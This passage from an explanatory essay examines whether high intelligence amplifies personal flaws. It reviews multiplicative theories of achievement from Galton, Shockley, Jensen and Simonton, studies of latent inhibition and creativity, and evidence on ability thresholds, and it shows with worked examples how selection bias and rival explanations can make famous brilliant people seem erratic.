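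There is moderate evidence that ability amplifies prior beliefs, a pattern closer to Silver's claim. Ability can help people defend false beliefs as well as true ones. A doctor who rightly believes that a vaccine is safe will look hard at a study that appears to show harm, and a more able doctor is more likely to find the study's mistake. A doctor who wrongly believes that the vaccine is dangerous will look just as hard at studies showing it is safe, and an able one can usually find something to object to. More able people are also more likely to start with the true belief, at least about vaccines, where greater sophistication went with the scientific view in both parties.

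## Exceptional achievement: theories in which ability multiplies other traits

Among ordinary employees, the effects of ability and motivation were nearly additive. But Silver was writing about people who change history. Several theorists have argued that the effects of traits multiply in such people, so great achievement takes high ability together with several other strengths.

### Galton's three ingredients and Shockley's eight

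In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the scientist Francis Galton attributed eminence to "ability combined with zeal and with capacity for hard labour". He thought that a man with all three would become eminent despite almost any obstacle, and that few men won high reputations without them. His cousin Charles Darwin replied that he had always believed that men, except for fools, did not differ much in intellect, only in zeal and hard work.

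Galton wanted to show that the combination was inherited, and he did not say whether its parts multiply. Multiplication would explain why few people succeed without all three, because a score near zero on one quality makes the whole product small. Adding the scores and requiring a high total would also explain it. If each quality is scored out of 10 and eminence requires a total of at least 27, nobody who scores below 7 on any quality can be eminent.

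The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later took up eugenics, proposed a model in which traits are literally multiplied together. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) counted scientists' publications and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968) describes a typical set of these figures, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

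The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* sets out the explanation Shockley offered. To publish a paper, a scientist has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. have the determination to submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

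If $p_1$ is the chance of getting past the first step, $p_2$ the second and so on, then

$$\text{rate of publication} \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_8$$

If publishing a paper takes eight steps and a person's abilities at those steps multiply together, someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every step will publish $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as much as average. For example, a scientist who succeeds at each step two thirds of the time will finish about 4 per cent of projects, while one who never fails, and so is 50 per cent better at each step, will finish them all. If the eight abilities added together instead, being 50 per cent better at every step would raise output by only 50 per cent.

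In this model, the same weakness loses a productive scientist more papers than an average one. Suppose that in four years an average scientist publishes one paper and a star publishes 26. If both take criticism badly enough to halve the sixth factor, the average scientist loses half a paper and the star loses 13. Both lose half their output, so the amplification would disappear on a logarithmic scale.

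Even after the loss, the star still publishes 13 times as much as the average scientist did before any loss. Shockley's model therefore explains how brilliant people can waste more than others, but not how they could do worse than a less able person with the same flaw.

Shockley also thought the model implied that laboratories should hire the best researchers even at high salaries, because they might earn 50 to 100 per cent more than average while producing ten times as much. At double the pay and ten times the output, each paper costs a fifth as much in wages. But readers of the blog post pointed out that collaborators can make up for a person's weaknesses. A scientist who writes badly, for example, can find a co-author who writes well. Smith explained Musk's success in the same way. As a company founder who was good at hiring, Musk could be poor at several necessary things as long as he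 recruited people who were good at them.

### Theories of genius

Jensen (1996), in *Giftedness and Genius*, put the idea in its shortest form:

$$\text{Genius} = \text{High Ability} \times \text{High Productivity} \times \text{High Creativity}$$

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist best known for his disputed claims about race and intelligence, used "ability" to mean mainly general intelligence. He traced productivity to "mental energy", a kind of constant arousal that he thought might come from stimulants the body makes. One candidate was uric acid, which resembles caffeine. In one study of university professors, its level in the blood correlated at 0.37 with how often they published. He used psychoticism, the hostile and unconventional trait that Buckingham also measured, to represent creativity.

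The formula would explain why many people with high IQs achieve little. Jensen quotes a professor of biophysics who complained that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, had plenty of motivation for intellectual play but little for anything worthwhile. The formula would also explain how the composer Richard Wagner, whose childhood IQ one researcher estimated at about 140, achieved more than the many other people who score that high. Jensen thought Wagner owed much of his originality to the same psychoticism that gave him a "horrendous character".

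Jensen wrote that many geniuses are prone to psychosis, but that their intelligence and strength of character keep it under control. If so, ability multiplies the creative benefits of psychoticism while reducing one of its dangers. This fits the idea that intelligence is simply useful better than it fits Silver's claim.

Jensen also called high ability a "threshold" trait, meaning that it is necessary for genius but not sufficient. He cited a study of creative writers, mathematicians and architects whose average intelligence score was at the 98th percentile and whose lowest was at about the 75th. If genius is the product of ability, energy and creativity, more ability always helps, and enough of the other two can make up for mediocre ability. But if ability is a threshold, nothing can make up for falling short of it, and ability beyond it may add little. Jensen did not choose between these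 two accounts. He called his chapter a "think-piece" and supported it mostly with anecdotes. His formula is a hypothesis, which he never tested by measuring all three factors in the same people.

In 1999 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a more exact theory of talent. He proposed that talent in a field is the product of several partly inherited components, each raised to a power that reflects how much it matters in that field:

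$$\text{talent} = C_1^{\,w_1} \times C_2^{\,w_2} \times \dots \times C_k^{\,w_k}$$

If any necessary component is zero, so is the talent. Different mixtures can produce equal talent. If two components have equal weight, scores of 2 and 8 give the same product, 16, as scores of 4 and 4. The theory also explains why great talent rarely runs in families as strongly as height does, since a child who inherits all but one of the components may have no unusual talent. Because the components can develop at different ages, a talent may appear late, or a child prodigy may become an ordinary adult.

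### Why products give lopsided results, and what else does

Suppose each of Shockley's eight factors either multiplies a scientist's output by 1.5 or divides it by 1.5, with equal chances. Someone with four good factors and four bad ones produces 1 unit. Someone with eight good ones produces 26, and someone with eight bad ones produces 0.04. These two extremes are equally rare, but the first is 25 units above the middle and the second is less than one unit below it. About one person in seven has at least six good factors, and these people produce just over half of the total output.

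Real output is at least this lopsided. Jensen cites Price's Law, a rough rule that half the contributions in a field come from the square root of the number of contributors. By this rule, 10 people would produce half the work in a field of 100, and 100 people would produce half in a field of 10,000. Counts of publications, patents and musical compositions all have a long upper tail. Jensen says the logarithms of these counts follow a bell curve, as we would expect if output were the product of many factors.

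Jensen called this only "consistent with" a product, because other processes also produce long tails. If success brings grants, assistants and invitations, a scientist whose output grows by 20 per cent a year after an early stroke of luck will produce about 27 times as much after 18 years. This matches the gap in Shockley's example without any difference in ability or character. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the biblical verse in which those who have much receive more. It also involves multiplication, but it compounds success from year to year instead of multiplying one trait by another.

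The choice of measure can make achievement look even more unequal. *How much do people differ in productivity* (80,000 Hours, 2021) points out that scientists may cite a paper because everyone else already cites it, so citations could be extremely unequal even if scientific ability is not. A book can sell any number of copies without more work from its author, and a writer's existing fans help sell the next one.

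Shockley also suggested another explanation, in which thinking power is skewed across people even before other traits are counted, because ideas come from combining other ideas. Someone who can hold 10 ideas in mind can form 120 different groups of three, while someone who can hold 15 can form 455. A 50 per cent advantage in memory therefore gives nearly four times as many combinations. If this is right, the multiplication happens within ability, and other traits might only add to it.

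The shape of the tail gives some evidence about the process behind it. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort distributions of output into four families and link each to a different process. The log-normal curve, which becomes a bell curve in logarithms, goes with output that grows in proportion to what a person has already produced. An exponential tail, which thins out faster at the very top, goes with people who add to their output at different steady rates. In 229 samples of output, from film directors to bank tellers, the exponential family was the likely best description of about three quarters. This is evidence against theories that predict log-normal curves everywhere, but the shapes are easy to confuse. Gwern, in *Leaky Pipelines*, notes that data researchers had described with a third curve, the power law, sometimes fit a log-normal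 better.

Even a perfect log-normal curve wouldn't show that intelligence was one of the factors, or that any of the others was a trait. A better test would measure intelligence and persistence in a few thousand scientists and check whether persistence adds more papers for the more intelligent ones. Zener reports that Shockley instead started from the shape of the curve and deduced the factors.

### Creative people who filter out less

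High ability may also turn an apparent weakness into a strength. Most people and animals learn to ignore things that have never mattered, such as a humming fan. If the ignored thing later becomes important, they are slow to notice. Psychologists call this slowness latent inhibition. People in an acute phase of schizophrenia tend to show less latent inhibition, as if they could not ignore irrelevant things.

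*Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals* (Carson, Peterson and Higgins, 2003) combined two studies of young people with high IQs. Those who had achieved more in creative fields showed less latent inhibition (effect size r = 0.31). In a small group of 25 participants under 21 with unusually high achievement in one field, low latent inhibition was seven times as common as high latent inhibition.

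Shelley Carson told the Harvard Gazette in 2003 that low latent inhibition, combined with exceptional flexibility of thought, leads to mental illness under some conditions and to creative accomplishment under others. Her later theory is that the same openness to stray information can overwhelm one person and give another ideas. According to *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences*, the qualities that protect people include strong reasoning and working memory (the capacity to keep several things in mind while using them).

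In the regression, this would be an interaction in which a trait's effect changes sign. Suppose weak filtering lowers creative achievement by 1 point at an IQ of 100, and its effect rises by 1 point with each additional SD of intelligence. Weak filtering would then make no difference at an IQ of 115 and add 1 point at 130. Under Silver's claim, a bad trait would instead do more harm as intelligence rises. Weak filtering could be called a good trait instead, but then it should not harm less intelligent people.

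Everyone in the 2003 studies had a high IQ, so the results can't show that weak filtering harms less intelligent people. Lambert reports in *Ideas Rain In* that Carson later mentioned a preliminary, unpublished study in which weak filtering combined with good working memory also predicted creative achievement. This fits Carson's theory but adds little without published data.

A more recent experiment repeats part of the finding. In *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory*, Badiola-Lekue, Arriola and colleagues (2025) had 116 Spanish students play a baseball video game in which the ball arrived too fast to hit by watching it. Players could hit it only by noticing that a dog barked just beforehand. Half the students had already heard the bark ten times when it signalled nothing, and they hit fewer balls than the other half. Among the students who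 had already heard the bark, those who hit more balls also thought of more, and more unusual, uses for a lunch box, a sock and a sponge (a correlation of 0.305).

In the other half, the same correlation was only 0.09. Badiola-Lekue and colleagues took this to mean that the link depends on latent inhibition, not just on being good at the game. However, with 58 students in each half, a gap this large between two correlations would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment also did not measure IQ or real creative achievement, so it could not test whether ability changes the effect of weak filtering. At least one experiment using a related learning task found no link with creativity.

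Badiola-Lekue and colleagues also suggest that the students who hit more balls may have been able to ignore the bark but quick to attend to it again once it became useful. In that case the creative students were more flexible, which is a strength at any level of ability, and had no weakness for intelligence to correct.

### Whether extra ability keeps paying

If ability stopped mattering above a certain level, it could hardly explain why a few exceptionally intelligent people have such large effects. The psychologist David Hambrick reviews the evidence in Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?* and argues that ability still matters above an IQ of about 120, contrary to the view popularised by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. He cites a study by Paul Sackett and colleagues of four datasets, each with thousands of people, in which performance at work and in education rose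 with ability in a straight line.

In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested the same question on 48,558 people from four representative American and British studies that had followed them from youth. Higher ability went with better results on most measures of education, work, health and social life. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line typically explained only another 0.1 per cent of the differences between people. They found no level at which more ability stopped helping, and almost no sign that it did harm.

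Samples like these still contain few people at the very top. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 people who scored in the top 1 per cent at about age 13, roughly an IQ of 135 or more. They had taken the SAT, a test for students several years older, so even the most able had room to score higher. More than 25 years later, those from the higher quarters of the group had more accomplishments, such as doctorates and patents, than those from the lower quarters. Lubinski and Benbow argue that the apparent threshold is an illusion produced by tests that are too easy or achievements that are too common.

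The Swedish study by Keuschnigg and colleagues seems to contradict this, since average ability stopped rising among the best-paid men. But it compared the average ability of men at different pay levels, while Brown and colleagues compared the later results of people at different ability levels. These comparisons can show different patterns. Suppose 950 men have IQs of 115 and 50 have IQs of 145. The chance of a high salary is 20 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second, and the chance of a huge one is 2 per cent and 4 per cent. The second group is twice as likely to reach either pay level, yet the average IQ is about 118 at both.

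| | IQ 115 | IQ 145 | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salary | 190 men | 20 men | 118 |
| Huge salary | 19 men | 2 men | 118 |

The men with IQs of 145 are twice as likely as the others to earn either salary. The effect of ability only appears to level off because the average IQ is the same in both rows.

The plateau counts against the simplest version of the multiplicative theories. If pay were a product of ability and several other factors, and the logarithm of each followed a bell curve, average ability would keep rising with the logarithm of pay. The Swedish result suggests that something else, such as luck or family connections, varies so much that it determines who earns the most.

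### Managers and presidents

Leadership is the main case in which higher intelligence appears to become a disadvantage. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers at private companies, most of them in Europe, and collected ratings of how they led. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. Simonton had predicted in 1985 that the peak would come about 1.2 SDs above the average of the group being led. That is an IQ of 118 in a group with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, but 142 among physicists with an average of 130 and an SD of 10.

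Simonton reasoned that followers find it hard to understand a leader who is much more intelligent than they are. This could help explain why some brilliant people look foolish, but unlike Silver's explanation, it would apply even to a leader with no particular flaws, because the difficulty would come from the gap in intelligence itself. The ratings measure how the managers appeared to others, not how well their teams performed. Relatively few managers scored far above the peak, so the fall in ratings is less certain than the rise.

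By contrast, Hambrick reports that in Simonton's study of American presidents, those with higher estimated IQs tended to rank higher for greatness, and the relationship was linear, with no peak. No president has taken an IQ test for researchers, so in 2006 Simonton estimated the IQs of the first 42 from information such as their education, academic honours, occupations and preferences. The estimates ranged from 118 to 165, with Ulysses S. Grant, Warren Harding and James Monroe lowest and John Quincy Adams, Thomas Jefferson and John F. Kennedy highest. The estimates also correlated with a ranking of presidents compiled by Silver.

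Both results could be right, because historians and managers' colleagues judge different things. A president who baffled his contemporaries might still have made decisions that look wise a century later.

But the estimated IQs are much weaker evidence than test scores. Academic honours reflect diligence as well as intelligence, and in the eighteenth century a college education depended heavily on a family's money. If diligence raises both a president's estimated IQ and his performance, the two will be correlated even if intelligence has no effect on performance. A similar problem arose when commentators inferred Musk's IQ from his career.

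The sample is also very small. With 42 presidents, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.55. Even a reliable correlation would show only that intelligence helps presidents, not that a trait such as recklessness did more damage in more intelligent ones. Testing for that would take thousands of cases.

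## Why famous people are poor evidence

Most people who find Silver's claim plausible are probably thinking of famous examples like Musk rather than statistical studies. These examples can mislead because people become famous partly through their traits, so famous people are not a representative sample of brilliant or flawed people. Statisticians call this selection bias.

### A worked example of selection bias

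In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 10 per cent are brilliant and 10 per cent have a serious flaw, such as a violent temper. The two traits are unrelated, so flaws are as common among brilliant people as among everyone else. But both traits affect a person's chance of becoming prominent.

| | People | Chance of prominence | Prominent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant, unflawed | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
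| Brilliant, flawed | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Ordinary, unflawed | 81,000 | 1% | 810 |
| Ordinary, flawed | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

Of the 950 prominent people who are brilliant, 50 are flawed (5.3 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 819 prominent people (1.1 per cent). An observer who knew only the prominent people would find flaws almost five times as common among the brilliant ones and might conclude that brilliance damages character, even though it causes no flaws in this example.

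The gap appears because the flaw cuts an ordinary person's chances by nine tenths but only halves those of a brilliant person, perhaps because employers put up with a bad temper in someone they can't replace. In proportional terms, brilliance buffers the harm that the flaw does to a career. The observer has therefore seen the result of buffering and mistaken it for something sinister about brilliance. (In percentage points, the flaw costs the brilliant person more, 5 against 0.9, so here too the answer depends on the scale.)

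Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, give a formula for the size of the distortion. The odds of being flawed are 1 to 18 among the prominent brilliant people and 1 to 90 among the other prominent people, a ratio of 5. When two traits are unrelated in the population, this ratio depends only on the four chances of prominence:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.10 \times 0.001} = 5$$

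If the flaw halved everyone's chances, the 0.001 would become 0.005 and the ratio would be 1, meaning no distortion. If it reduced an ordinary person's chances only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, 8.2 per cent of the prominent ordinary people would be flawed, and brilliance would seem to protect people from flaws. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to traits that vary by degree. In its model, the distortion is proportional to the interaction between the two traits in an equation for the logarithm of a person's chance of selection.

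A list of famous people could therefore make brilliance look harmful, harmless or protective, depending on how people become famous. Personal experience can be unreliable for the same reason. The forum post *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* suggests that intelligent people tend to choose friends who are either very clever or strong in some other quality they value. Among those friends, the two qualities then seem to conflict, as cleverness and diligence can among students at a selective university. In the author's simulation, the qualities were positively correlated in the population but negatively correlated among the friends. A reader objected that, by this reasoning, everyone should see the same conflict, not just intelligent people. The author replied that the result depends on the rule for choosing friends, and got a positive correlation with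 a different rule.

Research on top performers has the same problem. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed fields such as science, music, sport and chess and concluded that among the best adults, those who reached the highest peaks had tended to do less well when young. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a reply by the researcher Michel Nivard, who argued that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. Someone who was mediocre at 12 needs some other advantage to become world-class, so those who do are an unusual group. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports the same kind of distortion in simulations and in records of chess players and athletes tracked over time.

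### Mental disorders among people with high IQs

The idea that very intelligent people are unusually troubled owes a lot to one survey. In *High intelligence*, Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, all of whom had scored in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. Of these, 26.8 per cent reported a diagnosed mood disorder, such as depression, compared with a national average of 9.5 per cent. For anxiety disorders, the figures were 20.0 and 10.9 per cent. The researchers suggested that a highly active mind goes with an overreactive nervous system.

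But the members were selected by more than their test scores. They had chosen to join Mensa and its list of research volunteers, and only 20 to 25 per cent of the people on that list responded. Many may also have taken an IQ test because they had problems as children, since parents and teachers often arrange one for that reason.

Suppose 9.5 per cent of all people with high IQs have a mood disorder, the same as the national average. If those with a disorder were three and a half times as likely as the rest to take the survey, 27 per cent of the respondents would have one. That would be a strong selection effect, but other things could also have widened the gap. For example, no comparison group answered the same questions, so the national averages came from different surveys.

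In *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (2022), Williams, Peyre and colleagues avoided the selection bias of Mensa samples by using UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British volunteers. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the national average with 236,273 who scored within two standard deviations of it. The high scorers' odds were 31 per cent lower for general anxiety and 33 per cent lower for post-traumatic stress disorder. The groups did not differ significantly on any other mental disorder, although the study had too few cases of rare ones, such as bipolar disorder, to test them well.

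UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than most British people, so selection could have affected this study too. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) was much less exposed to selection because it used the compulsory army tests of 272,351 Norwegian men, about 96 per cent of those born in the country in the 1970s who were still alive to take them. It then checked which of these men a family doctor or emergency doctor had diagnosed with a mental disorder between the ages of 36 and 40. The share with any disorder fell steadily as ability rose, from 30 per cent in the lowest of nine groups to 10 per cent in the highest, which covered roughly the top 4 per cent.

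Intelligent men might be less willing to see a doctor, but that reluctance would have to explain a threefold difference. Nordmo and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared brothers, though it was weaker, so family background can't fully explain it.

Bipolar disorder, which involves periods of mania as well as depression, may be an exception. In Norway it was only weakly related to ability. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies, in New Zealand and Sweden, that suggest a higher risk among able people. Mania can make a person grandiose and reckless, so a few famous cases could easily make brilliance and instability seem to go together in general.

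None of these figures shows whether depression, for instance, costs an intelligent person more in work or friendships than it costs others.

### How elite samples can hide an interaction

Studying only exceptional people can also conceal a real effect. Kell and Wai (2019) point out in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that height has almost no correlation with performance among professional basketball players, and that some studies find a negative one. Height is still useful in basketball. The correlation is weak because nearly all professionals are tall, and a team will hire a shorter player only if he is exceptionally good at something else.

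Interactions suffer more from this than simple correlations do, because they depend on the range of both variables. McClelland and Judd show that if intelligence and a trait are independent, and both are measured from their averages, then

$$\text{Var}(g \times T) = \text{Var}(g) \times \text{Var}(T)$$

When scores are measured in SDs, intelligence and diligence each have a variance of 1 in the general population. Suppose their SDs are only half as large among leading scientists. Each variance is then 0.25, and the variance of the product of the two scores is about 0.06, one sixteenth of its usual value, so a study needs 16 times as many people to detect the same multiplier. In the earlier example of marks, detecting a strong multiplier took 125 people and detecting a weaker one took 3,900. Among the scientists, it would take 2,000 and more than 60,000.

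Simulations in *Methodological Artifacts in Moderated Multiple Regression and Their Effects on Statistical Power* (Aguinis and Stone-Romero, 1997) show that studies can miss even a very large interaction. In one set, each study had 60 people in two unequal groups, and a trait correlated with the outcome at 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. About half of the studies detected this difference when their samples covered the trait's full range, but only about a quarter did when the samples covered a fifth of that range.

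Samples of successful people also leave out the people whose flaws kept them from succeeding. In the worked example, 50 of the 1,000 brilliant but flawed people became prominent, but 100 would have without the flaw. The flaw did the most damage to the missing 50. A researcher might find that a bad temper barely affects the work of eminent scientists, even if it has ended the careers of many equally able scientists. So a study of the elite that finds no amplification is weak evidence against Silver's claim, and a list of brilliant eccentrics does little to support it.

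### Inferring intelligence from success

There is usually no test score for famous people, so commentators infer their intelligence from their success, as they did with Musk, and then cite it as the cause of that success. If IQs are guessed this way, "high-IQ" people would appear to have enormous effects even if intelligence had nothing to do with success. Labels make this worse. Commentators call a reckless man a flawed genius if he builds a large company, but an equally intelligent and reckless man who goes bankrupt at 30 is a fool to his neighbours and never enters the comparison.

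Success is some evidence of intelligence, but weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose success is the sum of ability, drive and luck, which are unrelated and count equally. Someone four standard deviations above average in success, about one person in 30,000, would on average be 2.3 standard deviations above average in each of the three. For ability, that means an average IQ of about 135, with 95 per cent of such people within 24 points of it. Attributing their success entirely to ability would give an estimate of 160.

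Kell and Wai use a somewhat better proxy, attendance at a college whose students' average admission-test scores were in roughly the top 1 per cent of the population. They found that 43 per cent of American billionaires had attended one, compared with 34 per cent of people worth at least $30 million. So had 41 per cent of senators and 21 per cent of members of the House of Representatives. College usually comes before the fortune or the election, so the inference is less circular. But ambition and family money can help someone both get into Harvard and succeed afterwards, and the friends they make there can also help them succeed.

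Choosing people by their childhood test scores, rather than their fame, avoids the problem. Kell and Wai report on people who took the SAT at about 13. In a group from the top 1 per cent, 5 per cent later held a patent, compared with 15 per cent in a group from the top 0.01 per cent. This is evidence that intelligence helps, but to test Silver's claim, researchers would also need to know which of these children were reckless or diligent.

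### Rival explanations of the brilliant but erratic public figure

Even if a famous person is both very intelligent and prone to damaging mistakes, intelligence might not be what makes the mistakes so damaging.

Wealth and power could enlarge the effects of anyone's traits. A man with a bad temper may ruin a family dinner, but if he owns a company, he can close a department in anger. Heirs would make a useful test because they gain control of companies without having to earn it. If power is the explanation, arrogant heirs who control companies of the same size should do about as much damage whether they are brilliant or of average ability, but if intelligence amplifies arrogance, the brilliant ones should do more.

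This comparison would not show whether intelligence helps flawed people gain power in the first place. To check this, researchers would need to test people when they are young and follow all of them, whether or not they become powerful.

Success may also make people overconfident. Silver himself gave this explanation in his interview with 80,000 Hours and called it "winners' tilt". Poker players use "tilt" for emotional play that costs them money, usually after a loss, but Silver thinks winning can be just as bad. He estimated that the best player in the world might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a tournament with 10,000 entrants. That is ten times the average entrant's chance, but the result still depends overwhelmingly on luck. Someone who wins a bet that others thought foolish gets both the money and the pleasure of proving them wrong. Silver said the feeling is hard to get over after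 two such wins, and named Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as possible cases.

He also described his own experience of fame. After his forecasts of the 2012 election made him well known, strangers often recognised him when he went out for coffee, and he noticed people became more sycophantic as his fame grew. He thought Twitter's instant feedback made all this worse. The gifted boy in Plato's *Republic* also goes wrong through flattery.

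Overconfident people may also be more likely to become famous. Suppose 1,000 equally able investors each make two bold bets in a row, each with a one in ten chance of paying off. About ten will win both, and journalists will write about their genius. If those ten make a third such bet, about nine will lose and seem to have lost their judgment, even though only their luck has changed. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and chance in decisions, uses the term "hubris channel" for how competitions can select winners partly for their bias. It also notes that performance tends to decline after a promotion simply because exceptional runs rarely continue.

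Records from before and after a lucky win could distinguish between these accounts. If winning changes people, they should take worse risks afterwards, whatever their IQ. If the winners were always overconfident, they should have taken equally bad risks all along. If only their luck has changed, their results should get worse while their decisions stay the same. If intelligence amplifies the harm done by overconfidence, intelligent investors should lose more money than equally overconfident investors who have had the same wins and have the same money at stake.

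A brilliant person's blunders may also come from working outside the field they know. If skill in two fields correlates at 0.3, people three standard deviations above average in one will average only 0.9 standard deviations above in the other. That is better than about four people in five, but probably worse than most professionals in that field. If this explains the blunders, they should cluster in unfamiliar fields and become rarer with experience. If intelligence instead amplifies a flaw such as impatience, the flaw should also do unusual damage in the person's own field.

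A single life can fit several of these explanations. Silver interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, five or six times around the time it collapsed. Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, talked constantly about expected value, the average payoff of a gamble with each outcome weighted by its probability. Yet Silver told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried was "a pretty bad EV maximiser", and estimated that his decision to testify at his trial added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. His skills as a trader may not have helped him judge how a courtroom would see him. But Silver also suspected a self-destructive streak, and suggested that Bankman-Fried had adopted a public persona and forgotten that it was one.

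Finally, the public pays most attention to extremes. Suppose everyone makes ten foolish decisions a year. If newspapers report all ten of a billionaire's and none of a dentist's, readers will think the billionaire is unusually erratic. Extreme results also tend to come from people whose results vary a lot. *Decision System Engineering* cites an analysis of schools in Pennsylvania in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 per cent, four times as many as there would be if size made no difference. Chance affects an average more when there are few pupils, so small schools should turn up unusually often among both the best and the worst. Similarly, people who stake everything on a few large bets will be common among both spectacular successes and failures, whatever their IQ.

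Researchers could check whether attention explains the pattern by choosing people before their careers play out and counting every decision they make, instead of relying on news reports. For example, they could test the intelligence and recklessness of all the founders who registered a company in a given year, then record every large investment those founders made. Reckless founders should waste about the same share of their money at every level of intelligence if attention explains the pattern, but the most intelligent of them should waste the largest share if intelligence amplifies recklessness.
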